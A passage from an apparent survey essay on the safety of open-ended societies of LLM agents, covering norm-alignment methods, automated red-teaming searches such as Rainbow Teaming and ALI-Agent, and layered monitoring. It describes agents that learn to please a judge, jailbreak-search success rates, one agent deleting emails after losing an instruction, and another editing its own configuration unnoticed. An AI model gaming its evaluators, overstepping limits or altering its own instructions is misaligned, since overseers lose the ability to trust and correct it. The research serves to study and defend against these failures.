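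Cooperation is still evidence about some risks, because a society that can agree on rules and keep its members alive is less likely to collapse as the Grok world did. But if the village's agents worked together to book every restaurant table in the next town, they would score perfectly on cooperation while the people there could not eat out. So testers need to measure harm to outsiders separately from how well the agents get along.

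## Aligning agents with norms that change

If the village's agents all approve of booking up the next town's restaurants, an agent needs a standard that doesn't come from its neighbours in order to refuse. If its designers fixed its norms in February, when the café served people in order of arrival, it would ignore the booking list in June and start needless quarrels. An agent that adopts whatever the village currently does would accept the booking list, but it would also accept a later rule that newcomers get no tables.

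Early methods for keeping agents up to date could not distinguish a harmless change like the booking list from a harmful one like the ban.

### Survival of the best adapted

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, proposed EvolutionaryAgent, a method that replaces agents that don't fit the current norms. Each agent has a personality, a career and an outlook on life, all written into its prompt. The method repeats four steps:

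1. Agents act and talk in a simulated society and remember what happened.
2. An LLM judge reads each agent's past actions and its answers to a questionnaire about the current norm, then gives it a score and written feedback.
3. The program removes the lowest-scoring agents and replaces them with the offspring of high scorers. Children mix their parents' traits, and a language model may rewrite some of them.
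4. After several rounds of this, the norm changes. The new norm depends on what the top-scoring agents did and on a direction that the designers chose.

The society, EvolvingSociety, ran from 2000 to 2050, with a new norm every decade and an evaluation every two years. In the main experiments, the designers skipped the fourth step and wrote all the norms in advance. The norm for 2000 was good education for everyone, for 2020 it was environmental sustainability, and for 2040 it was stronger democratic institutions.

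Li and colleagues compared their method, EvolutionaryAgent, with ReAct and Reflexion. In both of these, an agent reasons before it acts and sees the judge's feedback, and in Reflexion it also writes reflections on that feedback. Agents using either method scored lower whenever the norm changed, then recovered. EvolutionaryAgent's scores stayed fairly stable, and with the better models they rose. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a varied population probably already contains a few agents that suit the next norm.

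That is plausible, but the same judge's scores were used both to select the survivors and to measure the result. Removing the low scorers raises the average score even if no agent's conduct improves. GPT-4's scores came close to those of human raters, but the default judge was the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Agents could also easily score well on the questionnaire just by sounding good. In 2040, they were asked how they contributed to technology that reinforces democracy. A "Quantum Reality Architect" scored 5 out of 7 with an answer about partnerships, inclusivity and feedback systems. An "Augmented Reality Experience Designer" scored only 3, although it proposed virtual tours of government buildings and simulations that teach citizens their rights. The lower-scoring answer is arguably more concrete, and neither answer shows what the agent would do if democracy conflicted with its goals.

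No decade's norm required the agents to do anything wrong, so the experiment tested whether they could keep up with changing norms, not whether they would refuse to follow a bad one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well agents fit the norms, even if the norms are oppressive, and that norms could become unethical. They recommend that regulators check periodically and step in.

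### What a small error in the score does

Selection makes errors in the judge's scores add up. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that aligned agents score 0.80 on average, and that agents which have merely learned to satisfy the judge score 0.85. Call the latter "pleasers". If agents reproduce in proportion to their scores, then

new share of pleasers = old share × 0.85 / average score

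| Generation | Share of pleasers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.801 |
| 25 | 4% | 0.802 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.809 |
| 76 | 50% | 0.825 |
| 100 | 81% | 0.841 |

The ratio of pleasers to aligned agents grows by 6.25% per generation, which takes pleasers from 1% to half the population in about 76 generations. The average score rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the score would think alignment was improving.

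EvolutionaryAgent selects by rank, so a small lead in score counts as much as a large one. If it replaces the bottom half of the population at every evaluation, pleasers always outscore aligned agents, and children resemble their parents, then the pleasers' share doubles each time, rising from 1% to 64% in six evaluations. Real scores are noisier, and a single pleaser in a small population could die out by chance.

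By the same arithmetic, an independent check would have to remove 6% of the pleasers in each generation to stop them from spreading under proportional selection, because 0.85 × 0.94 is just under 0.80. Under selection by rank, it would have to remove half of them in each generation.

### Selection without a judge

In a working economy, nobody has to score the agents, because those that gain more resources can make more copies of themselves. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates this with 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The farms grow barley or hops and trade to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every farm follows a short written constitution, which it revises after each round, and new farms inherit their parent's constitution.

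All the farms started with a rule to send at least half their beer to humans. A farm that drops the rule can expand twice as fast, so selection works against it. Some populations therefore also started with rules about trade. "Enforcers" refused partners who didn't commit to sharing, and "norm enforcers" also refused partners who weren't selective about their own partners. Chassang ran each version ten times for 100 rounds:

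| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing only | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, all three populations sent only about 6% of their beer to humans. The norm enforcers also rejected so many trades that humans got hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers. The farms' sharing rules became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, though the farms rarely abandoned sharing outright.

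Rewriting may have caused some of this decline without any selection. In each round, the program had a 25% chance of rewriting one of a given farm's principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest round as context. If the program picks evenly among the ten slots in a constitution, it overwrites the sharing rule in 2.5% of farms per round. After 100 rounds, only about 8% of family lines would still have the original rule, even if the parents of new farms were chosen at random. A control with random parents would show how much selection added. But rewriting alone doesn't explain why the enforcers did better, since every population went through it.

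Chassang's mathematical analysis suggests why norm enforcers eventually fail. They can drive out a rare selfish farm because nobody trades with it. But if repeated mutations put the norm enforcers in the minority, they have few trading partners left and still give away much of what they produce. He therefore proposes "pragmatic" norm enforcers, which share and exclude others only while they are a large enough majority. In his simulation, they kept alignment higher and for longer than the other constitutions did. But they send humans nothing whenever their share of the population falls below a threshold of at least half, which is when humans can least rely on anyone else.

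### Learning norms from simulated neighbours

Another approach lets agents learn norms from one another instead of replacing agents that don't fit. In 2023, R. Liu, R. Yang and colleagues introduced Stable Alignment, which trains a model on records of a simulated society. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes three components of the method, in which the model learns to copy good answers (imitation), criticise answers (self-criticism) and revise them (realignment). According to *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the method produced better social alignment than training against a static reward.

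*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) uses a single model to simulate a society. Before answering a request, the model plays everyone the answer might affect and writes out the consequences. It then uses a summary of that scene to guide its answer. This should help when a request would harm someone outside the conversation, although the model can only simulate people it identifies as affected.

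Both methods depend on simulated people reacting as real people would. Simulated approval can also be the wrong training target. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites growing evidence that training models with simulated users is promising, but it studies the misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences.

CRSEC, which Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, stores norms as readable text instead of training them into the weights. Its name stands for creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance. A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, start with personal norms and campaign for them. Others pick up norms from conversations or by watching other agents. If a norm passes a check, the agent adds it to a database that it consults when it plans and acts.

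Ren and colleagues tested this in Smallville with ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, and ran the simulation five times for two days each. By the end, every agent had adopted and followed "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public". One smoker, Carlos, put out his cigarette after a complaint but lit another in the café 12 minutes later. He adopted the norm after a second complaint and reminded someone else of it the next day.

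The results on tipping are more informative about who shapes a norm. At the start, five agents favoured tipping and five opposed it, but two of the three norm entrepreneurs were in favour. Tipping became the norm in all five runs. Ren and colleagues conclude that the norm entrepreneurs shaped the outcome. That is likely, but the language models may simply have been biased towards tipping. A fair test would also need runs in which most of the norm entrepreneurs opposed it.

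CRSEC checks whether a norm follows from the conversation or thought that suggested it, whether the agent already has it, whether it is labeled correctly, and whether it conflicts with the agent's existing norms. It does not check whether the norm is good. An agent that had already accepted the ban on newcomers would reject a later norm of welcoming everyone, because the two conflict. CRSEC is therefore better at explaining how a society gets its first norms than how it replaces them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that harmful norms could arise and leave preventing them to future work.

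Designers can read and correct norms stored as text, which is hard to do with norms that training has spread across a model's weights, but text is also easier to lose. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that was instructed to ask before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's memory filled up, the program condensed it and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

### How long does a learned norm last?

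Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, have a mathematical model of how agents learn norms and lose them. In each situation, an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct, and the environment rewards one of the two. The agent counts what it has seen. If it starts without an opinion, then

probability of breaking the rule = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

where n is how often it has met the situation and k is how often the environment rewarded breaking the rule. If humans always reward following the rule, the probability shrinks towards zero. Suppose the agent then moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks:

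| Lessons in following the rule | Task-only lessons until it breaks the rule half the time | Task-only lessons until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Training an agent in the rule a hundred times as much makes its disposition a hundred times harder to reverse, but delays the first violation only about ninefold. If the agent's memory fades, however, so that each new lesson moves it a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen, seven task-only lessons are enough to reverse any amount of earlier training.

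Fading memory has the advantage of letting an agent follow a real change in what people want. An agent that has counted 1,000 evenings of queueing will take a long time to accept the booking list, while a forgetful one accepts it within a week or so. But the forgetful agent accepts the ban on newcomers just as fast. Changing how quickly an agent learns therefore can't solve the problem, because it affects good and bad changes alike.

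### Adaptive alignment

Sheth and colleagues argue that alignment must keep changing with an open-ended system. They suggest updating safety objectives and training signals as the system meets new situations, and adjusting the model of human preferences when people's feedback shifts. They also suggest treating the alignment mechanism as a second agent that evolves alongside the first. They do not test these proposals experimentally, and they concede that the techniques they would build on were mostly designed for fixed tasks.

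Their own list of risks includes a serious objection to this plan. AI systems can change what people value, so human preferences may adapt to the system instead of the other way round. Suppose diners in the next town get used to never finding a table and stop complaining. A system that tracks their feedback would then treat booking everything up as acceptable. To detect this, designers could also ask people who have had no contact with the agents. If only the diners who live with the system have changed their minds, the system may have caused the change, although they may also have learned something the others don't know.

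Another problem with letting the alignment mechanism evolve is that it may drift in the same direction as the agents it corrects, in which case neither will act as a check on the other. Adaptation is also risky in itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports, as Zhao and colleagues do, that safety can degrade as an agent accumulates memories.

### Whose norms count?

These methods all need norms to adapt to, but they differ in whose norms they use. In EvolutionaryAgent's main experiments, the designers wrote the norms. CRSEC's agents settled on norms among themselves, but the designers had chosen the campaigners and what they stood for. In Chassang's economy, humans write the first constitution but have no say in what happens to it afterward.

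The agents' own norms deserve some weight on questions of coordination. Agents may know better than the designers whether bookings or queues suit their café, and if the choice affects nobody else, there is little reason to overrule them. But social alignment means accordance with human values, so a norm isn't acceptable just because it is popular among agents. Chassang's farms, for example, moved away from sharing because it slowed their growth, and this doesn't show that humans had stopped wanting beer.

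There is a practical reason to give designers authority: they can change the system, and others can hold them responsible for it. But they are few, and a company may prefer norms that suit its business. The people whom the agents affect have the strongest claim, because they bear the consequences, but it is hard to find out who they are and what they want. Diners in the next town may not know that the village exists, and they may disagree about what would be fair.

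*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reduce conflict between values and norms in systems of people, organisations and software by refining the norms and influencing the members' values. For software agents, this influence is ordinary training. It needs much more justification when it is used to make people's values match a system's norms, since it could make a bad norm look legitimate.

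### Pluralism, fixed principles, or both

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what counts as appropriate depends on the situation. People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and an AI that writes comedy should behave differently from one that answers customers. On this view, there is no single list of norms to load into every agent. A village with several communities could have several sets of conventions, and agents would learn which applies where. But Leibo and colleagues also maintain that humans ultimately make all judgements about whether an AI's conduct is appropriate.

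An agent that adapts to context has to recognise the context correctly, and others can mislead it. A neighbour might falsely claim that everyone in this café turns newcomers away, or the village might really have adopted that custom. Either way, the agent needs a reason not to turn newcomers away that doesn't depend on local practice.

Brennan and colleagues calculate what happens when people never want an agent to take a certain action, such as sharing a confidential document. Over 139 encounters, an agent that has to learn this from scratch shares the document 4.5 times on average, and has less than a 1% chance of never sharing it. A built-in, fixed principle against sharing it prevents every violation, and later training can't undo it. Learning by experience is the wrong method when one violation is enough to end a deployment or hurt someone badly.

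But agents that always obey a prohibition can't learn that it was a mistake. In the same model, if people want the document shared in 5% of cases, a population that never shares it dies out after 20 encounters on average. That exaggerates the harm, because the model gives no descendants to any copy that chooses wrongly, while a real assistant that refuses a reasonable request usually just annoys a customer. Still, refusing reasonable requests does some harm, and an agent with hundreds of prohibitions would refuse many of them.

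The obvious compromise is to fix a small core of rules and let other conventions change. Sheth and colleagues suggest rules that agents should never violate, which could form such a core, though they admit that no set of rules covers every unsafe behaviour. In the village, the core might forbid agents to exclude outsiders from the café but leave them free to choose between queues and bookings. This is more promising than either extreme because it lets agents adapt where mistakes would do little harm, but not where the harm would be grave.

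The designers still have to decide how to word the core. If it only says "treat people fairly", the village's conventions will determine what "fairly" means, and the ban on newcomers can return as a fair reward for loyal customers. A more specific rule is harder to reinterpret but more likely to be wrong in a case that nobody foresaw. Some harms, like the overbooked café, also come from many acts that are each permitted. The core therefore has to limit their combined result, for example by requiring that a share of tables stay open to outsiders. Somebody has to measure that result, because no single agent can see the total.

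The core also needs a way to change, since the designers will get some of it wrong. If the agents can amend it by themselves, it is another convention, subject to the same pressures that eroded sharing in Chassang's farms. People outside the society, including some of those the agents affect, should therefore keep the power to amend it.

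## Searching for failures with open-ended methods

People outside the village can amend a bad rule only once they know it is bad. They could wait until the café turns a newcomer away, or look in advance for situations where the rule fails. Writing those situations by hand is slow, and designers will mostly think of failures that resemble earlier ones. Open-ended methods can do some of this work, because a method that searches for unfamiliar robots or pictures can search for unfamiliar failures instead.

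### Nine failures, or one failure nine times

MAP-Elites is a simple form of quality-diversity search, the kind of search that produced the Core War programs. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it roughly like this:

1. Choose a score and a few dimensions on which examples can differ. Divide each dimension into ranges, so that the combinations form the cells of a grid.
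2. Generate some random examples, put each in the cell where it belongs, and keep the best one per cell.
3. Pick a stored example at random and change it a little.
4. Test the new example to find its score and its cell.
5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Then return to step 3.

Mouret and Clune give the example of finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. A safety tester can use the same procedure with harm as the score, so that each cell holds the most harmful situation found.

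In the village, the dimensions could be the size of the group and the scarcity of café tables. The score could be the share of newcomers who go a whole week without a table. These are invented results:

| | Tables to spare | Just enough tables | Too few tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 5%: an agent forgets to unlock the door | 15%: friends hold places for one another | 40%: regulars never leave |
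| 25 agents | 10%: newcomers can't find the booking list | 55%: the booking officer favours regulars | 95%: programs grab every booking |
| 100 agents | 70%: a false notice says "members only" | 75%: agents copy one another's refusals | 90%: agents sell their places |

A search for the single worst situation would keep finding programs that grab bookings. It might return nine versions of that failure that differ only in how the program works. The designers would ban such programs and might think they had fixed the café, but the other eight problems would remain.

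The grid also shows that the effect of adding tables depends on the size of the village, which nine versions of one failure can't show. Adding tables cuts exclusion from 95% to 10% with 25 agents, but only from 90% to 70% with 100 agents, so a large village apparently needs a different remedy.

Keeping varied examples can help the search itself, because changing an example in one cell sometimes produces a good example for another. For instance, enlarging the village with the biased booking officer to 100 agents might reveal how refusals spread in a larger group. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better examples for each cell than separate searches did.

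They also warn that some cells may stay empty, either because no such example exists or because the search failed to find it. A low score is ambiguous in the same way. The 5% in the first cell is the worst result the search found, so small villages with plenty of tables may still be unsafe.

Chance can also make a situation look worse than it is. Suppose every situation in a cell has the same 10% chance of ending in disaster. If the search tries 20 of them once each, there is an 88% chance that at least one ends in disaster. The search will store that one as the worst, although it is no worse than the others. Testers should therefore rerun the stored situations before reporting them.

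### Hard but not impossible

A search for maximum harm also tends to find impossible situations. If the café has no tables, every newcomer goes without one no matter how the agents behave. Researchers who generate worlds for training agents have the same problem.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) consider a program that makes mazes by placing blocks. Random placement rarely produces anything like a wall. A program designed to minimise the agent's reward can put the goal out of reach. They use the term "unsupervised environment design" for the general task of automatically choosing such settings to suit the agent's current abilities.

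Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that tries the same maze. The program that designs the mazes then tries to maximise regret:

regret = second agent's reward − first agent's reward

An impossible maze gives zero regret because both agents fail, and an easy one gives zero because both succeed. The program gains only from mazes that one agent can solve and the other can't. In the village, an earlier saved version could play the part of the second agent:

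| Situation | Newcomers who get a table in the earlier village | In the current village | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables to spare | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| No tables | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Just enough tables | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's best result minus the first agent's average, so luck can raise the estimate. Suppose both agents succeed half the time in a maze and get four attempts each. The second agent has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 even though the agents are equally good. This bias may do little harm in training, but a tester should compare the agents' averages.

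Regret also misses any failure that both sides share. If every saved version of the village has booked up the next town's restaurants, doing it again adds no regret. An impossible task can also be informative if the tester cares about how agents fail. Agents can't seat newcomers in a café without tables, but they can choose whether to lie to the newcomers about it. A safety tester therefore needs a direct measure of harm as well as regret.

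POET, the predecessor of the Enhanced POET system mentioned earlier, controls difficulty differently. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generated obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and trained a two-legged walker for each one. They started from an older method that evolves mazes together with maze solvers and keeps a maze only if some current solver can get through it. That rule excludes impossible mazes, but it also excludes mazes that a solver could learn with a little practice. POET instead keeps a course if training seems likely to produce a solution.

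POET also periodically tries the walker from one course on the others. The researchers report that these transfers were essential, and that neither training directly on some of the hardest courses nor building up to them step by step worked. *Enhanced POET* (2020) nevertheless describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

This suggests starting tests from situations the village already handles and changing them gradually. If testers jumped straight to 1,000 agents and no tables, the village would probably collapse and they would learn little from it.

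### Searching for mistakes in football

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced MADRID, a method that combines MAP-Elites with regret. The paper used it to search for failures in TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to control a team in a football simulator. TiZero is a group of neural networks that learned by playing, not a society of LLM agents, but its players also have to coordinate.

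The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. They also used 51 reference teams: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple built-in bots. Each test was a starting position for the ball and 20 players. The program created new tests by moving the ball and all the players by small random amounts. It then measured whether, on average over four repetitions, the reference team did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself.

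TiZero was slightly better than the reference teams on random starting positions, but a nominally weaker team outperformed it on about 90% of the positions that MADRID found. Random testing alone would have missed most of these weaknesses. The researchers then watched the highest-scoring cases and saw TiZero pass to offside players, shoot into its own goal and fail to stop an opponent who simply moved slowly.

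Those descriptions are more useful than the 90% figure because a developer can try to fix a specific mistake such as an own goal. The percentage doesn't measure how often TiZero makes mistakes in ordinary matches. MADRID can put players almost anywhere, so some of its positions may never arise in a match. Each test also lasted at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full game, so the tests miss mistakes that take longer to develop.

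### Searching for prompts that break a model

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model produce unsafe answers. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. At each step, the program chose a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells where earlier attempts had done badly. One language model rewrote the prompt to fit that cell, the target model answered it, and a judge compared the answer with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The program then stored the prompt that had produced the less safe answer in that cell.

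After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures mean that a persistent search found a working prompt for nearly every cell, not that the models complied with over 90% of harmful requests. The models are old and small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it would be to break a new one.

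The cells alone did not guarantee variety, because a prompt can fit several categories at once and the same successful trick could fill much of the grid. So the researchers rejected new prompts that were too similar to their parents. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have preferred the less informative collection.

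It also matters who judges the answers. On 100 examples, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, which is reassuring. Other comparisons in the paper are less so:

- The search also produced 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours. One classifier counted successes for 7 of the behaviours, while another counted 41.
- In a test on cybersecurity, the automatic evaluator counted every prompt as a success against all four target models. A human expert confirmed between 80% and 94%.

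A search makes a judge's errors worse, for the same reason that it makes lucky runs look like serious failures. If the judge sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the search is likely to find such an answer and store it. Separate evaluators produced the final count, which reduced this risk, although one of these evaluators also influenced which cells the search tried next.

*RainbowPlus* (2025) extends the method by storing several prompts per cell. Its success rate averaged 81.1% across twelve models. It generated 10,418 unique prompts against the model Ministral, compared with 100 for the original method. Thousands of these prompts could exploit the same weakness, so the larger count doesn't show that they reveal many more kinds of weakness.

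### Scenarios that adapt to the model's answers

*ALI-Agent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates audits of what a model approves of. It starts with a description of misconduct, such as eating on a train where the law forbids it. GPT-4 turns the description into a realistic scenario, using the most similar case from a memory of past successes as a guide. The tested model is asked whether it agrees with the conduct, and a smaller model judges the answer. If the tested model identifies the problem, GPT-4 uses that answer to rewrite the scenario so that the misconduct is less obvious.

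The researchers tested ten models on six collections of misconduct. These are average failure rates for four of the collections, next to the best competing method in each:

| Collection | ALI-Agent | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore train regulations | 42.8% | 17.3% |
| Everyday social norms | 59.2% | 50.8% |
| Stereotypes, first collection | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Stereotypes, second collection | 29.8% | 39.1% |

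ALI-Agent found far more failures than a simple hostile system prompt did on the train regulations, but fewer on both collections of stereotypes. Adaptive testing therefore doesn't always find the most failures.

Its failure rates also depend on how many attempts it makes. On these four collections, a model fails if it approves of either the first scenario or the rewritten one. A model that errs at random on 20% of scenarios would fail 36% of these tests.

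A more serious problem is that the rewriting can remove the misconduct along with the warning signs. In one of the paper's examples, a swimmer intentionally distracts rivals before a race. In the rewritten version, the swimmer claims an urgent need for the toilet and distracts them "inadvertently". A model that excuses the second swimmer may have understood the scenario correctly. Three computer science students reviewed 200 of the 11,243 scenarios and unanimously judged over 85% to be realistic and faithful to the original misconduct. This is good evidence for most of the scenarios, but the rewritten ones that a model fails are the most likely to be ambiguous, so they should be checked separately.

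### From single models to societies

*RainbowPlus* and Rainbow Teaming, as described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), still test one target model at a time. A society needs different tests, because its failures may come from interactions between agents that each answer every prompt well.

*Human Values Matter* simulates communities of LLM agents and identifies values that strongly shape how a community behaves. When the researchers misspecified these values, they saw communities collapse and agents turn to deception and power-seeking. A tester could build on this with a quality-diversity search that makes agents' values one dimension and scarcity another, then looks for the most harmful outcome in each cell.

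In the village, a language model could make the small changes by rewriting a newcomer's personality, a notice or the terms of a trade. Some dimensions could describe what happens during a run instead of how it starts, such as how much power one agent gained and whether the harm fell on villagers or outsiders. The search would then look for a harmful village where nobody is in charge as well as one with a tyrant.

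The main obstacle is cost. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. Each of Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 steps took a short exchange with a model, but each of Emergence AI's simulated towns ran for 15 days. Two thousand such runs would take 82 years if done one after another, and running them in parallel would save time but not money.

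Testers could instead restart a saved village shortly before an important decision and run it for a day. That would make the search practical, but it would miss failures that develop slowly, like the lies about credits in the Claude town. A reasonable compromise is to search with short runs and then let the most worrying villages continue for weeks.

### Benchmarks that change with the system

Sheth and colleagues propose that benchmarks for open-ended systems should evolve alongside them. As a system gains abilities, its benchmark would change the difficulty of the tasks, the complexity of the environment or the evaluation criteria. They also want red teams to test the whole process as it unfolds, using hostile inputs or environments that encourage unsafe inventions. They suggest that language models could generate some of these, as in Rainbow Teaming. Both proposals are still research directions.

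The case for changing benchmarks is strong, because a February test about queues can't show what a booking officer does in June. Sheth and colleagues also expect changing benchmarks to make it possible to assess safety over time, but this doesn't follow. As with a change of judge, a higher failure rate could come from the new tasks and criteria instead of the village.

ALI-Agent has a version of this problem even when the tested models stay the same. Because it rewrites scenarios in response to each model's answers, different models face different scenarios. The scores are a useful measure of how easily ALI-Agent found failures in each model, but they are not results from the same test.

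A full grid also covers only the dimensions chosen for it. The café grid has a result in every cell, but it doesn't show what happens when agents have longer memories or can write programs. Adding dimensions quickly becomes impractical, since ten dimensions with three ranges each make 59,049 cells. And like any fixed list of behaviours, the grid can't include a dimension that the society hasn't invented yet.

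The failures that a search finds can become irrelevant too. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming evolved against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, while prompts evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time. If the village's developers switch to another model, their old prompts may stop exposing failures, or they may work almost as well as before. A test about booking programs also becomes pointless if the village abolishes bookings, but testers should still keep it because customs can return.

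Some researchers see open-ended methods mainly as a way to make AI systems more robust. Sheth and colleagues accept that benefit but argue that the risks of open-ended systems still need to be analysed. I agree, because the searches themselves carry risks. They produce collections of working attacks, which are dangerous if they leak. On average, Rainbow Teaming's prompts kept about half their success rate when the researchers tried them on other models.

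### Combining fixed and changing tests

A follow-up experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* gives the best evidence for using both kinds of test. The researchers trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of the prompts the search had found. Among 300 similar held-out prompts, the share that worked fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked.

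The 0.3% shows that the training fixed the weaknesses already found, but a determined search could still find others, although the rate fell from 92% to 39%. A developer who had only the fixed prompts would have thought the problem was almost gone.

The village's testers could therefore keep an anchor set, whose situations, judge and scoring rules never change, and run a fresh search every few months with the same budget each time. They should also try the new tests on saved copies of the old village. Suppose each test is the worst situation that the search found for one cell, and these invented figures show how often each village does serious harm:

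| | Tests found in February | Tests found in June |
|---|---|---|
| Village saved in February | 50% | 45% |
| Village in June | 5% | 40% |

The village seems to have mostly learned to handle the February tests. Those tests suggest a tenfold improvement, but failures have become only slightly harder to find. The June village fails 40% of the tests found by searching against it, compared with 50% for the February village. On the June tests, the February village does hardly worse than the June village, though this comparison is a little unfair to the June village because the search chose those tests for making it fail.

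When a fresh search finds an important failure, testers can add it to the anchor set as part of a new, dated group and report each group separately, because adding it to an old group would change that group's score. They should also keep some anchor tests secret, since developers who train on them will raise the score without necessarily improving anything else. If the café closes, testers should mark the café tests as inapplicable, not passed. Otherwise the closure alone would make the village appear safer.

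The anchor set also needs some ordinary days, drawn at random from the village's logs. Tests found by a search show that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often the village fails, because they were chosen because they produce failures. If the search finds a way to exclude every newcomer, for example, the designers should also find out how often that happens.

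## Oversight and limits while the system keeps changing

The village keeps changing between rounds of tests, so its designers also need to monitor and limit it while it runs. Limits that are too tight will stop it from inventing anything. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between creativity and control, and illustrate it with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell one another. The free society might also discover a new weapon and give it to everybody, while the controlled one might never get the technology.

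Open-ended systems are hard to control partly because designers influence what they produce only indirectly, through incentives that they hope will lead to what they want. The agents then develop aims of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to biological evolution, which favours organisms that survive and reproduce but produced humans who use birth control and care about justice. They regard this difference between what evolution favours and what humans pursue as the source of nearly everything of moral worth. A method that held agents strictly to their original incentives might therefore prevent good surprises as well as bad ones.

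Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. Sheth and colleagues have since made more specific proposals in *Position*, though they haven't tested them:

| Proposal | What someone measures | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Layered monitoring | signs of harm in each artifact | a cheap automatic monitor, then costlier models or people |
| Overseers that change with the system | the risk of new kinds of artifact | a second AI system that keeps learning |
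| Exploration near safe behaviour | distance from behaviour known to be safe | a program that rejects or penalises distant behaviour |
| Complexity or novelty budgets | how complex or different each new artifact is | a program that blocks or delays artifacts |
| Fixed rules | whether an action breaks a rule | the agents, or a model that checks them |

### A monitor that gets worse unnoticed

People can't read everything that an open-ended system produces. FunSearch, a program mentioned by Sheth and colleagues, needed about a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins. Layered monitoring saves people's time by showing them only what a low-compute monitor flags as suspicious.

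Suppose the village produces 10,000 artifacts a week and 1% are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Then the agents invent new kinds of harm, and the monitor catches only 60%:

| | Before the new harms | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful artifacts flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless artifacts flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Total for people to review | 585 | 555 |
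| Harmful artifacts missed | 10 | 40 |

Four times as many harmful artifacts get through, but the reviewers' workload falls by only 5%. Chance alone often moves the weekly total by 20 or more, so the designers could not detect the problem from a single week's figure. The number of confirmed harms falls more clearly, from 90 to 60, but the designers could easily mistake this for better behavior in the village.

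Reviewers could also check a random sample of the artifacts the monitor let through, but only 40 of those 9,445 are harmful. A sample of 500 would nearly double the reviewers' workload and contain about two harmful artifacts on average, and about 11% of the time it would contain none. It would take less work to plant harmful artifacts and count how many the monitor catches. These should include new kinds of harm, such as those found by a fresh search, because the monitor may miss them while still catching every kind it could detect in February.

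These figures depend on reviewers recognising harm, which becomes harder as artifacts grow more complex. Sheth and colleagues suggest requiring systems to explain their reasoning in ordinary language, but this helps only if the explanation matches what actually led to the decision.

People can also take too long to notice a problem. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about an agent on OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Monitors therefore need to watch agents' instructions as well as their outputs. People also need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. The user whose agent deleted emails after losing an instruction could not stop it remotely.

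### Overseers that learn

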